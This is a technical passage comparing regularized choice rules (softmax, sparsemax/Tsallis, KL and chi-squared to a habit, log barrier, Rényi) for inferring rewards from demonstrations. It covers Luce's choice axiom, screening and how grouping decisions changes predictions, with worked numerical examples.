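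π(a) = π₀(a)exp(Q(a)/λ) / Σ_b π₀(b)exp(Q(b)/λ),

where π₀(a) is how often the chooser takes action a on average over all the situations that might arise. This is softmax weighted by a prior. If every action has the same π₀, it is ordinary softmax.

Because the chooser sets π₀ as part of the plan, some actions can get zero probability even with Shannon entropy. Suppose a prize worth 1 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, the other door hides nothing, and a third action gives 0.6 for certain. At λ = 1, the best plan is to study the doors a little and then open one, which finds the prize 73 per cent of the time. This plan is worth 0.62 after subtracting the penalty for attention, so the chooser never takes the certain 0.6. An analyst who can see behind the doors observes the chooser opening the empty door 27 per cent of the time and never taking the action worth 0.6. Neither softmax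 nor sparsemax can fit this behaviour, because both give better actions at least as much probability as worse ones.

In this account, λ measures how hard it is to acquire information, and it should depend on circumstances. In Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' model, λ falls as the available time grows. People choose according to their initial bias when they have no time, and they find the best action when they have unlimited time. A value of λ estimated from hurried demonstrators would therefore be too high for the same people when they have more time. The prior π₀ also depends on the setting, since a driver's prior reflects the roads that driver usually faces.

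The index q has no counterpart here unless the analyst changes the cost of information, which does produce other choice rules. *Identification of a class of index models* (2020) cites a proof that every random-utility model meeting certain conditions matches a costly-attention model in which the prior stays constant. Sparsemax with four or more actions is not a random-utility model, so the proof neither provides an attention cost that would yield it nor rules one out.

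### Screening

The most direct explanation of a zero probability is that the demonstrator never considered the action. A driver going to the airport compares two or three routes and never thinks of the hundreds of others. There is less formal work on this explanation than on the others. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues mention in a footnote that in 2016 they dropped the assumption of positive probabilities and described choice rules by the "optimality" of their support.

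Sparsemax, like screening, excludes actions below a cutoff, but an action that enters its support starts with a probability near zero. Suppose instead that someone choosing among actions worth 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3 discards every action worth less than some cutoff and applies softmax at λ = 1 to the rest. With a cutoff just above 0.3, they take the first two actions with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. If the cutoff falls just below 0.3, the third action's probability jumps from zero to 0.21. Every strongly convex regularizer gives probabilities that change continuously with the values, so none can reproduce this jump.

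A penalty on the number of options under consideration does produce jumps. Dong and Mononen characterize preferences over lotteries with such a penalty, which depends only on how many different prizes are possible. We can apply the idea to choice by adding a Shannon bonus and subtracting 0.1 for each action the person keeps in play. At λ = 1, before the penalty, keeping the second of the four actions adds 0.60 to the value of the state, the third adds 0.24, and the fourth adds 0.06. The fourth adds less than the 0.1 penalty, so the chooser keeps three actions and drops the worst. Because this penalty is not convex in the probabilities, the standard theory of regularized MDPs does not cover it.

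If sparsemax or one of its relatives does stand in for screening, λ and q describe how noisily the person chooses between near-equals and how bad an action has to be before the person drops it. q sets the ratio of this cutoff to the noise. With two actions and the same sensitivity near a tie, the cutoff is 1.4 times as large at q = 1.5 as at q = 2, and 5.4 times as large at q = 1.1. Someone who fixes q = 2 therefore assumes that anyone who chooses carefully among good options also drops mediocre ones early.

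Screening causes a more serious problem for reward inference. People screen actions by appearance, because working out each action's value would take the effort that screening is meant to save. A driver may never think of an excellent route because it uses an unfamiliar road. The sparsemax rule assigns zero probability to an action only when its true value is low compared with the others, so the analyst would infer a low reward for an action that the demonstrator had overlooked.

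Choice frequencies may not distinguish shifts of attention between options from a nonlinear taste for mixtures. Fosgerau and Rehbeck consider people for whom the appeal of an option depends on how it compares with the others on offer. If these people's choices satisfy a general monotonicity condition, which implies that raising an option's own value never makes that option less likely to be chosen, then some convex cost gives exactly the same choice probabilities. Fosgerau and Rehbeck suggest using decision times or brain activity to tell the two explanations apart, but most sets of demonstrations include neither.

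### Starting from a habit

The regularizers so far favour the uniform distribution. An analyst who thinks demonstrators start from habits can instead penalize departures from a habitual policy π₀. The usual penalty is λ times the KL divergence of p from π₀. It gives the same prior-weighted softmax as the costly-attention account, except that π₀ is fixed and need not be a sensible policy. An action has zero probability under p only if it has zero probability under π₀.

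Here λ is the strength of the habit. The log odds between two actions equal their difference in value divided by λ, plus their log odds under the habit, and the analyst can estimate only the sum from the choices. The demonstrator who took the four actions 41, 33, 20 and 6 times in a hundred might value them all equally and have habits in those proportions. To learn anything about values, the analyst needs to learn the habit from another source, such as choices the demonstrator made when nothing was at stake.

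The chi-squared divergence penalizes departures from the habit by their squares:

Ω(p) = (λ/2) Σ (p(a) − π₀(a))²/π₀(a).

The same derivation as for sparsemax gives

π(a) = π₀(a)[(Q(a) − μ)/λ]₊.

If no action drops out, this equals π₀(a)[1 + (Q(a) − Q̄)/λ], where Q̄ is the average value under the habit. The chooser scales each habitual frequency up or down in proportion to how far the action's value is above or below average. An action whose value is λ below the average gets zero probability. Because μ is the same for every action, a strong habit protects a bad action from elimination only by pulling down the average. Under the KL penalty, no finite shortfall in value eliminates a habitual action.

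With a uniform habit over n actions, the chi-squared rule is sparsemax with strength nλ. This removes the difficulty with fine control grids, where sparsemax at a fixed λ described a more precise demonstrator as the grid got finer. In the earlier example of a control whose value falls in equal steps, the chi-squared chooser's average loss at λ = 1 rises only from 0.40 with 11 settings to 0.42 with 1,001. The chi-squared version is more plausible for demonstrators who steer or push, since how finely an analyst records the steering angle doesn't affect how well someone drives.

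### Power-law errors

The log barrier, Ω(p) = −λ Σ log p(a), is the regularizer that Hofbauer and Sandholm used as their counterexample. It becomes infinite as any probability approaches zero, so no action drops out. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

π(a) = λ/(μ − Q(a)).

The Tsallis rule approaches this form as q goes to zero, up to a rescaling of λ. When a very bad action's shortfall grows tenfold, the chooser becomes only ten times less likely to pick it. Lin and colleagues' Cauchy model has the same property for large shortfalls. They point out that its name refers to the shape of the regularizer and does not imply that the chooser evaluates actions with independent Cauchy noise.

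Such errors are hard to believe when the stakes are high. Since π(a)(μ − Q(a)) = λ for every action, each terrible action lowers the chooser's expected value by about λ, no matter how bad it is. A driver who chose this way at λ = 1 would take an action that loses 1,000 about once in a thousand decisions, and one that loses a million about once in a million. Under softmax, and under Tsallis entropy with q between 0 and 1, the expected loss from an error goes to zero as the error gets worse.

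A chooser with such heavy tails might still be a useful, cautious model of data with recording errors, because how disastrous an action would have been doesn't affect how often it is recorded by mistake. λ would then describe the recording process rather than the demonstrator.

### Rényi entropy

The Rényi entropy of order q is

R_q(p) = log(Σ p(a)^q)/(1 − q),

and it also approaches Shannon entropy as q goes to 1. Da Costa and Modenesi note that it is an increasing function of Tsallis entropy of the same index and that the two have the same maximizers. This is true when the analyst maximizes entropy alone over a fixed set of distributions, such as those whose average feature equals 0.92. An increasing function leaves the ranking of the distributions unchanged, so the same one comes out on top.

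Even then, the inferred reward changes. In the earlier one-state example, both entropies at q = 2 give the probabilities 0.60, 0.40, 0 and 0, but at λ = 1 the feature weight is 1 under Tsallis entropy with k = ½ and 3.85 under Rényi entropy. The weight measures how fast the entropy falls as the required average rises, which depends on the scale of the entropy as well as on the ranking.

Rényi and Tsallis entropies lead to different optimal policies when they are added to expected value as a bonus. The slope of the Rényi entropy is the slope of the Tsallis entropy (with k = 1) divided by Σp^q. A Rényi chooser therefore acts like a Tsallis chooser whose bonus has strength λ/Σp^q, which changes with the policy. At q = 2 this strength rises as the chooser spreads probability more evenly, from λ for someone who always takes one action to nλ for someone who spreads evenly over n actions.

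In a sequential problem, Tsallis and Rényi entropy can favor different policies even under feature matching. The objective sums the entropies of the individual states, weighted by how often the agent visits them. Converting Tsallis to Rényi entropy applies an increasing function to each term, and this can change which policy has the largest sum. Giving up a little entropy in one state to gain some in another may raise the Tsallis total but lower the Rényi total.

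For orders between 0 and 1, Σp^q and its logarithm are both concave, so the Rényi bonus is too. Above order 1, Σp^q is convex, and minus the logarithm of a convex function need not be concave. At order 2, the entropy is −log Σp² = −log(1/n + r²), where n is the number of actions and r is the Euclidean distance from p to the uniform distribution. Along a line outward from the uniform distribution, this is concave only while r² is below 1/n. With two actions, r² never exceeds 1/n = ½, so the entropy is concave everywhere. With three or more actions, it fails to be concave near the corners, where one action has most of the probability.

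Because of this failure, the order-2 Rényi chooser can switch abruptly to a single action. Suppose λ = 1 and one of ten actions is better than the other nine, which are equal. As the gap in value grows, the probability of the best action rises smoothly from 0.10 to about 0.26, then jumps to 1 at a gap of about 2.77. At that gap, the policies before and after the jump are equally good, so the reward no longer determines a unique policy, and the guarantees that rest on strong convexity no longer hold. The jump resembles screening, but the gap at which it occurs depends on the number of similar alternatives, which no behavioural account seems to predict.

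### The regularizers compared

The table gives the rule for a single state. The third column describes how an action's probability changes as its value falls further below the best action's.

| Regularizer | Do zeros occur? | How errors shrink as the gap grows | What the chooser is supposed to be doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | No | Exponentially | Misjudging each action independently, enjoying variety, or paying for control or information |
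| Tsallis, q above 1 | Yes | To exactly zero at a finite gap | Mixing among good actions and dropping poor ones; noisy judgement explains sparsemax only for up to three actions |
| Tsallis, q between 0 and 1 | No | As the power 1/(1 − q) of the gap | Making occasional very large errors |
| KL to a habit | Only where the habit has them | Exponentially, starting from the habitual frequency | Adjusting a habit, or paying for information with a fixed prior |
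| Chi-squared to a habit | Yes | In a straight line to zero while the support stays the same | Scaling habits by how far each value lies above or below average |
| Log barrier | No | In inverse proportion to the gap | Accepting about the same expected loss from every bad action |
| Rényi, order between 0 and 1 | No | As the power 1/(1 − q) of the gap | Making large errors, with a taste for spread that depends on the current policy |
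| Rényi, order above 1 | Yes | To exactly zero, sometimes in a jump | No established account |

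## Positivity and Luce's choice axiom

Regularizers also differ in how the chooser reacts to a change in the menu, the economists' term for the set of available actions. For example, an analyst who inferred a driver's values while every road was open has to predict choices from a smaller menu if a road closes. In the late 1950s, the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed two axioms that make such predictions simple. Softmax satisfies both, but sparsemax satisfies neither.

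### The axioms and Luce's theorem

Let p(a, A) be the probability of taking action a from menu A, and let p(B, A) be the total probability of the actions in a smaller menu B. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, state the axioms in this form:

- Positivity: p(a, {a, b}) > 0 for all actions a and b.
- Choice axiom: p(a, A) = p(a, B) × p(B, A) whenever B is part of A and a is in B.

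Under the choice axiom, it makes no difference whether someone picks from the whole menu at once or first narrows it to B and then picks from B as if nothing else were on offer. Writing the axiom for a and for b with B = {a, b}, and dividing one equation by the other, gives

p(a, A)/p(b, A) = p(a, {a, b})/p(b, {a, b}).

The odds between two actions are therefore the same in every menu that contains both, unless the ratio is 0/0.

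Luce's theorem (1959) is that a chooser satisfies both axioms exactly when every action has a score v(a) such that

p(a, A) = exp(v(a)) / Σ_b exp(v(b)),

where the sum runs over the menu. This formula clearly satisfies the axioms, because the denominator cancels from any odds. For the converse, pick a reference action r and let v(a) be the log odds of a against r when only those two are available. Positivity makes these log odds finite. In any menu that includes r, the odds of a against r are exp(v(a)), so the probabilities are proportional to exp(v). Removing r doesn't change the odds between the other actions, so the formula also holds for menus without r.

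The theorem does not link the score v to the value Q. A demonstrator who chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the squares of their values satisfies both axioms, provided no value is zero. Linking v to Q requires two more assumptions. The first is that v depends only on Q and increases with it, and the second is that adding a constant to every value leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Equal differences in Q then give equal differences in v, so v is linear in Q with some slope 1/λ. Every regularized rule is unaffected by adding a constant to all values, so softmax is the only regularized rule that satisfies both axioms and treats all actions alike.

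### Removing one action

Removing the action worth 0.8 from the running example at λ = 1 gives these probabilities:

| Action value | Sparsemax, all four | Sparsemax, without 0.8 | Softmax, all four | Softmax, without 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | – | 0.33 | – |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Under softmax, the odds of the best action against the one worth 0.3 stay at about 2 to 1 when the menu shrinks. Under sparsemax, they fall from infinity to 5.7 to 1, because the probability of the action worth 0.3 rises from zero to 0.15. The choice axiom would give that action a probability of 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09 in the full menu, but sparsemax gives it zero.

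This comparison holds the values fixed. In a road network, closing one road can also lower the value of roads that lead to it, so the analyst has to recompute Q before testing the axiom.

Sparsemax also breaks the axiom when every action has positive probability. At λ = 2, it takes the top three actions with probabilities 0.48, 0.38 and 0.13. Removing the third changes the other two probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45, which lowers the odds between them from 1.26 to 1.22. The difference stays at 0.10, because under sparsemax any two actions in the support differ in probability by their difference in value divided by λ, whatever else is on the menu. Softmax keeps the ratio constant instead. For other values of q, the constant quantity is the difference in p^(q−1).

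Under sparsemax, stronger competition from other actions makes the odds between two given actions more extreme. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, describe the opposite pattern, which they call decreasing selectivity. They suggest that people with limited cognitive resources take less care over options they are unlikely to choose, so strong competition should make the odds between two options more even. Tsallis entropy has this property when q is below 1 and the reverse when q is above 1. Fudenberg and colleagues present decreasing selectivity as something one might expect, not as a finding, but it is a reason to doubt that sparsemax describes people with limited attention.

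Luce's positivity condition applies to pairs of actions, and the choice axiom extends it to every menu. Under sparsemax, which does not satisfy the axiom, positivity on pairs need not carry over to larger menus. At λ = 1, the action worth 0.3 has probability 0.15 against the best action alone and 0.25 against the second alone, but zero when both are available. Fudenberg and colleagues use a case like this to distinguish regularized choice from random utility with independent, identically distributed noise. With such noise, an action that has some chance of beating each rival separately also has some chance of beating both at once.

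### Copies and junk

A good test of a choice rule is to add actions that should make little difference. Suppose that the menu contains n identical copies of the action worth 1.0 and one action worth 0.8. At λ = 1, the probability of the action worth 0.8 is:

| Copies of the 1.0 action | Sparsemax | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
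| 5 | 0 | 0.14 |

Someone who recognizes the copies as one option would keep taking the other action as often as before, but neither rule allows for this. Under softmax, adding copies reduces the other action's probability but never to zero, whereas under sparsemax five copies reduce it to zero, because the action's shortfalls relative to the copies add up to λ.

Horan (2018), in *Threshold Luce Rules*, traces the objection to Luce's axiom to Gérard Debreu in 1960 and to Daniel McFadden, who adapted Debreu's example in 1974. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, respond to the difficulties of Luce's model with a rule built on the attributes of options. Lin and colleagues instead group similar options and penalize each group's total probability, though someone still has to decide which options count as similar. Grouping also works for sparsemax.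 If almost all of the quadratic penalty falls on group totals, the five copies share a probability of about 0.60 and the other action keeps about 0.40.

Poor actions cause the reverse problem. If a hundred actions worth −1.0 are added to the top three, the sparsemax probabilities stay at 0.60, 0.40 and 0, while softmax's probability for the best action falls from 0.43 to 0.06 and the added actions together receive 85 per cent. The odds between the top two actions stay at 1.22, so softmax obeys Luce's axiom while predicting mostly bad choices. Lowering λ on larger menus reduces this problem, but it violates the axiom by changing the odds between any two actions of unequal value.

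Softmax is safer than sparsemax when the analyst's list of actions contains many near-copies of good actions, as happens when the analyst divides a steering control into fine steps, but sparsemax is safer when the list contains many actions that no demonstrator would consider.

### Zeros without giving up the choice axiom

A chooser can satisfy the choice axiom and still never take some actions, but the axiom greatly restricts which ones. *General Luce Model* (Echenique and Saito, 2017) gives an example of behavior the axiom rules out. Alice usually chooses wine over beer and beer over soda, but she sometimes chooses the other drink in each pair. When offered wine or soda, however, she never chooses soda.

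Alice's choices violate the axiom. She never takes soda over wine, so the axiom gives soda zero probability when all three drinks are available. She sometimes takes beer over wine, so beer must have positive probability in that menu. The axiom also requires soda's probability in the full menu to equal its probability against beer alone times the probability of choosing either beer or soda from the full menu. The second factor is positive, so soda's probability against beer must be zero, but she sometimes takes soda over beer. Sparsemax can reproduce her choices. With λ = 1 and values of 1.2 for wine, 0.6 for beer and 0 for soda, she takes beer over wine 20 per cent of the time, soda over beer 20 per cent of the time, and never soda over wine.

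Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, without positivity, the choice axiom describes a chooser who ranks the actions, possibly with ties, and randomizes only among the top-ranked actions on the menu. The probabilities follow Luce's formula, with scores that need not relate to the ranking. They also obtain this rule as a limit of softmax in which the noise vanishes and only a fixed bias toward certain actions remains. If the ranking follows value, the demonstrator is an optimizer, and the choice frequencies depend only on how the demonstrator breaks ties.

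The ranking could be coarser than value. Suppose someone treats every action worth at least 0.5 as acceptable, chooses among those by softmax at λ = 1, and takes the best action if none is acceptable. This person satisfies the choice axiom and takes only the top two actions in the running example. But like the screening rule described earlier, this rule has a jump. The second action's probability is 0.38 when its value is 0.5 and zero when its value is just below 0.5. The rule also depends on the absolute level of the values. Subtracting 0.6 from all four values leaves no action acceptable, so the person always takes the best one.

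No regularized chooser can behave this way, because regularized choices never depend on that level. Suppose such a chooser never takes the worse of two actions once the gap between them reaches some cutoff. Take three actions in which each step down is smaller than the cutoff but the two steps together are larger. The choice axiom then fails, as it did for wine, beer and soda. It can hold only if the cutoff is zero, meaning the chooser never takes a worse action. Among regularized choosers who treat all actions alike, only softmax choosers and perfect optimizers therefore satisfy the axiom. A regularized demonstrator who gives some actions zero probability but sometimes takes a worse action violates it.

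### Screening followed by softmax

This conclusion depends on the wording of the axiom. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use Luce's 1957 version. The version in his 1959 book, which Horan sets out, has two clauses. The first is the product formula above, but it applies only if each action on the menu has a positive probability of being chosen over each other action when only those two are offered. The second covers the remaining menus. If the chooser never takes x when offered only x and some other action on the menu, removing x from the menu must leave the other probabilities unchanged. Critics found this treatment of zeros artificial when the book appeared.

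Horan shows that choices satisfy the two-clause axiom and a transitivity condition exactly when the chooser first discards actions that are clearly inferior to another on the menu, then applies Luce's formula to the rest. The transitivity condition requires that if x is chosen at least as often as y when only those two are available, and y at least as often as z in the same sense, then x is always chosen over z if either of the first two choices is certain.

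Echenique and Saito give a simple case in which the chooser keeps an action if its score, multiplied by 1 + α, is at least the best score on the menu. With scores exp(Q/λ), this means that the action's value is at most λ log(1 + α) below the best. If λ = 1 and this cutoff is 0.6, the chooser keeps the first two of the four actions. Removing the second leaves the action worth 0.3 excluded, because it is still 0.7 below the best. If the best action is removed instead, the chooser keeps the action worth 0.3 and picks it with probability 0.38, against 0.62 for the second action. The odds between two actions are the same in every menu where both are kept, so an analyst can still infer differences in value from the log odds.

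Sparsemax satisfies the transitivity condition and the second clause. A policy that ignores an action remains optimal when that action disappears, because the smaller menu offers no new policies. Only the first clause fails. Screening violates other conditions:

| Property of the rule | Softmax | Sparsemax | Screening at a fixed gap, then softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action has positive probability | Yes | No | No |
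| Odds between two actions stay fixed while both have positive probability | Yes | No | Yes |
| An action with positive probability against each rival alone keeps it in the full menu | Yes | No | Yes |
| Removing a zero-probability action changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adding an action never raises another's probability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Probabilities change continuously with values | Yes | Yes | No |

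The last row follows from the second. The odds of choosing a surviving action over the best one depend only on the two actions' values, so they can't shrink to zero as the surviving action approaches the cutoff.

The fifth row may look surprising. Suppose that one action is worth 0.8 and ten are worth 0.3, again with a cutoff of 0.6. All eleven survive, and the chooser takes the action worth 0.8 only 14 per cent of the time. If an action worth 1.0 is added, it eliminates the ten weaker ones, and the probability of the action worth 0.8 rises to 0.45. Someone might plausibly choose this way if one excellent option makes many mediocre ones irrelevant to them. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) studies a more general version, in which the cutoff can vary with the menu and the screening stage can use a different scale from the second stage.

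The third row determines how these rules score on the consistency measure in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2023). The method keeps the options in each menu whose probability is at least some fraction of the most likely option's, then checks whether a single preference, possibly incomplete, could produce all the kept sets. It repeats the check for every fraction. Luce's model passes at all fractions, as do two-stage rules that meet a simple consistency condition.

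Sparsemax fails the test when the fraction is set at 10 per cent. The action worth 0.3 is kept when paired with either better action, since its probability is 18 per cent of the best action's and 33 per cent of the second's, but it is dropped when both are present. This is not a strong objection to sparsemax, because the test judges larger menus by choices from pairs. A sparsemax chooser maximizes the same objective in every menu and has a reason to stop mixing in a third option once two better ones are available.

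### Axioms for any additive regularizer

Fudenberg and colleagues ask what replaces Luce's axiom when the regularizer is Σ c(p(a)) for some strictly convex function c. This form, additive perturbed utility, includes Shannon and Tsallis entropy but not Rényi entropy, which is not a sum over actions. The first-order condition for an action with positive probability is

c′(p(a, A)) = Q(a) − μ(A),

where μ(A) depends only on the menu. Because c′ is increasing, an action's probability rises with its value and falls with μ(A), which measures how strong the competition is.

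This structure has two immediate consequences. The ranking of actions by probability is the same in every menu, and if one action is less likely in menu A than in menu B, so is every other action they share. A further condition, acyclicity, makes the rankings of actions and menus fit together. The following choices, from an example in the paper, satisfy the first two conditions but not acyclicity:

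| Menu | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 0.475 | 0.425 | 0.100 |
| x, y | 0.525 | 0.475 | – |
| x, z | 0.575 | – | 0.425 |
| y, z | – | 0.525 | 0.475 |

Suppose an additive regularizer produced these numbers. Since x is more likely in {x, z} than y is in {y, z}, Q(x) − μ(x,z) exceeds Q(y) − μ(y,z). Two equal pairs of probabilities give two equations: Q(y) − μ(x,y,z) = Q(z) − μ(x,z), and Q(z) − μ(y,z) = Q(x) − μ(x,y,z). Adding the inequality and the equations puts the same six terms on both sides of a strict inequality, which is a contradiction. Acyclicity rules out every such list of comparisons, of any length. If the data include all menus of two and three options and every probability is positive, acyclicity holds exactly when some additive regularizer with an infinite slope at zero fits the choices.

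Acyclicity is too strong when choice probabilities can be zero. Someone who always picks the best of three options chooses the other two with probability zero. Acyclicity treats those zeros as a tie, which contradicts the strict preference the person shows when only those two are available. A zero probability implies only that an action's value is at or below a cutoff. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore count equal probabilities as a tie only when they lie strictly between 0 and 1. For a finite set of options, this weaker condition holds exactly when some additive regularizer fits the choices, whatever its slope at zero. Sparsemax is the case where the regularizer is quadratic.

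Under every additive regularizer, adding an action never makes an existing action more likely (fifth row of the table above). Under sparsemax, for example, the amounts by which the scaled values exceed the threshold τ must sum to one. A new action can only add to that sum, so τ must rise or stay the same to keep the total at one, and no existing action becomes more likely. With three options, this property guarantees that some random-utility model fits the choices, which is consistent with the three-action noise model of sparsemax.

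A second characterization, which Fudenberg and colleagues call Ordinal IIA, is closer to Luce's axiom but doesn't extend to sparsemax. It requires an increasing function f, with f(0) = 0, such that the ratio f(p(a, A))/f(p(b, A)) is the same in every menu. Softmax satisfies this with f(p) = p. For sparsemax at λ = 1, the constant differences between positive probabilities suggest f(p) = exp(p), but exp(0) = 1, which violates the condition at zero. In the running example, the ratio for the actions worth 1.0 and 0.3 is exp(0.6) with all four actions available and exp(0.7) without the second. The ratio is smaller in the full menu because sparsemax gives the action worth 0.3 zero probability there, so the difference in probability is less than the difference in value.

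These conditions can be tested on limited data. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* notes that real data sets usually contain neither all menus nor all pairs, and it characterizes Luce's rule for whatever menus are observed, allowing zero probabilities. An analyst can check acyclicity on any finite collection of menus in a finite number of steps. With positive probabilities and a sufficiently rich set of options, Fudenberg and colleagues prove that choices determine both the values and the function c, apart from units and terms that don't affect choice. Varying the menu could therefore reveal the shape of the regularizer as well as the values. The proof assumes positivity, so it doesn't cover sparsemax.

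Dong and Mononen justify the additive form using a person's ranking of all lotteries, rather than the single distribution that each menu reveals. Given their other axioms, the regularizer is a sum exactly when replacing a part that two lotteries share never reverses their ranking, provided the prizes in that part differ from those elsewhere. They cite an experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck in which 82 per cent of subjects wanted their own choices to follow this principle, which is weaker evidence than if their choices had followed it. The principle also holds for additive regularizers whether their slopes are finite or infinite, so it gives no reason to prefer one value of q to another.

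## Combining and splitting decisions

Luce's axioms compare single choices from different menus. An analyst also has to decide what counts as one choice. Picking a lane and a speed can be modelled as one decision or two, and a route home as one decision or a series of turns. In a deterministic world without discounting, softmax predicts the same behaviour either way. Tsallis entropy doesn't, because it lacks two properties of Shannon entropy: the chain rule, which governs choices made in stages, and system independence, which governs unrelated choices.

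### The chain rule

Claude Shannon and Aleksandr Khinchin each derived Shannon entropy from requirements on a measure of uncertainty. Jizba and Korbel (2019), in *When Shannon and Khinchin meet Shore and Johnson*, list the four Shannon–Khinchin axioms for an entropy S:

- Continuity: S varies continuously with the probabilities.
- Maximality: for a given number of outcomes, S is largest when all are equally likely.
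- Expandability: adding an outcome with probability zero leaves S unchanged.
- Chain rule: S(A,B) = S(A) + Σ p(a)S(B|a), where S(B|a) is the entropy of B once A has turned out to be a.

Only Shannon entropy, up to a constant factor, satisfies all four. Tsallis entropy with q > 0 satisfies continuity, maximality and expandability, but it has a different chain rule. The pair (a,b) has probability p(a)p(b|a), and raising this to the power q gives the second stage a weight of p(a)^q:

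S_q(A,B) = S_q(A) + Σ p(a)^q S_q(B|a).

If A and B are independent, S_q(B|a) is the same for every a. Since Σ p(a)^q = 1 − (q − 1)S_q(A)/k, the rule becomes

S_q(A,B) = S_q(A) + S_q(B) + (1 − q)S_q(A)S_q(B)/k.

At q = 2 and k = ½, one fair coin has entropy 0.25 and two have 0.375, where simple addition would give 0.5.

Jizba and Korbel write the Tsallis chain rule with normalized weights p^q/Σp^q and a product term, which multiplies out to the version above. Together with the other three axioms, this rule singles out Tsallis entropy, just as the ordinary chain rule singles out Shannon entropy. Korbel (2026), in *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, adds that the rule for independent systems is symmetric and associative, so the entropy of three systems doesn't depend on how they are grouped. He therefore considers it a consistent way to combine entropies. These results apply to a given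 distribution, but when a chooser picks the distribution, the best choice can still depend on the grouping.

### Choosing in stages

Suppose three actions are worth 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3, with λ = 1 and no discounting. If all three are offered in a single step, sparsemax assigns them probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Now suppose the chooser first decides between taking the action worth 1.0 and going on to a second step, which offers the other two.

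At the second step the gap is 0.5, so the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. Reaching this step is worth 0.8625, which is 0.675 in expected reward plus 0.1875 in entropy. The gap at the first step is therefore 0.1375, and the chooser continues to the second step 43 per cent of the time. Overall, the three actions have probabilities of about 0.57, 0.32 and 0.11, whereas the one-step chooser never took the third action.

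Other orders give other answers:

| How the choice proceeds | Action worth 1.0 | Action worth 0.8 | Action worth 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax, one step | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Sparsemax, 1.0 or go on to the others | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Sparsemax, 0.8 or go on to the others | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Sparsemax, 0.3 or go on to the others | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Softmax, any of these | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

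The difference comes from the weight on later entropy. The causal entropy W of Lee and colleagues weights the entropy of the second step by p, the probability of reaching it. The Tsallis entropy of a single choice weights it by p^q. A branch then contributes

p × (expected value) + λp^q × (entropy) = p × (expected value + λp^(q−1) × entropy),

so a one-step chooser acts within the branch as if the regularization strength were λp^(q−1). In the example, p is 0.4 and q is 2, so the strength is 0.4. This is less than the gap of 0.5, and the chooser drops the worse action.

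Using the weight p^q throughout a sequential problem would give the same answer however the analyst divides the behaviour into steps. But a driver's behaviour at a junction would then depend on how likely the driver had been to get there, so the analyst could no longer solve the problem backwards from the end with the Bellman equation. With the weight p, the analyst can use the Bellman equation, but the answer depends on the choice of steps.

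How a decision is divided also affects how much the chooser values having options. Under sparsemax, a roundabout with four equally good exits adds 0.375λ to the value of the road leading to it, while two successive forks leading to the same four roads add 0.5λ. With 1,024 equally good destinations, a single choice adds just under 0.5λ and ten successive forks add 2.5λ, whereas Shannon entropy adds 6.9λ in both cases. The constant bound on the reward lost in a sparse MDP therefore relies on treating the actions as one choice. If a designer splits a large choice into two-way steps, the maximum possible entropy grows with the logarithm of the number of actions, as it does with Shannon entropy.

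### Unrelated tasks

Suppose a sparsemax chooser with λ = 1 faces two unrelated tasks, each with one option worth 0.5 and one worth 0. If the chooser handles them separately, it takes the better option with probability 0.75 in each. If it treats them as one choice, there are four combinations, worth 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The threshold is (1.0 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1)/3 = 1/3, so the probabilities are 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 0.

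The better option in each task now has probability 5/6. The tasks are also no longer independent, because a chooser who errs in one never errs in the other. Softmax gives the better option a probability of 0.62 in both treatments and keeps the tasks independent, since the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials.

The effect grows with the number of tasks. If n such tasks form a single choice, the sparsemax chooser errs in each with probability 0.5/(n + 1), which is below 5 per cent for ten tasks. Two errors would lower the value by 1, which is the gap at which sparsemax drops an option, so the chooser never makes more than one error across the n tasks.

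Including even an irrelevant choice in the model can change its predictions. Suppose a driver chooses between a road worth 0.5 and a road worth 0. Sparsemax predicts that the driver takes the better road 75 per cent of the time. If the analyst also records which of two equally good radio stations the driver picks, the four combinations are worth 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. Sparsemax then splits the probability equally between the two combinations that use the better road, so it predicts that the driver always takes that road.

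The product term in the rule for independent systems partly explains this result. When q is above 1, the term makes the entropy of a pair smaller than the sum of the separate entropies, which weakens the incentive to spread probability. Even a chooser who had to randomize independently in the two tasks would take the better option 84 per cent of the time.

The chi-squared penalty with a uniform habit removes some of the problem because its strength rises with the number of combinations. If it gives the better option a probability of 0.75 in each of two separate tasks, it gives the four combinations probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. Each better option therefore keeps its probability of 0.75, but the two errors still never occur together.

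For q below 1, the link is reversed, and an error in one task makes an error in the other more likely. At q = ½, λ = 1 and k = 1/q, the chooser errs in 41 per cent of tasks when the two are separate and in 44 per cent when they are combined into one choice.

### What counts as one decision

An analyst who uses Tsallis entropy therefore has to specify what the demonstrator treats as one decision. One option is causal entropy, which treats everything chosen during a single visit to a state as one decision. This suits a driver who decides at each junction but not one who plans the whole route before leaving.

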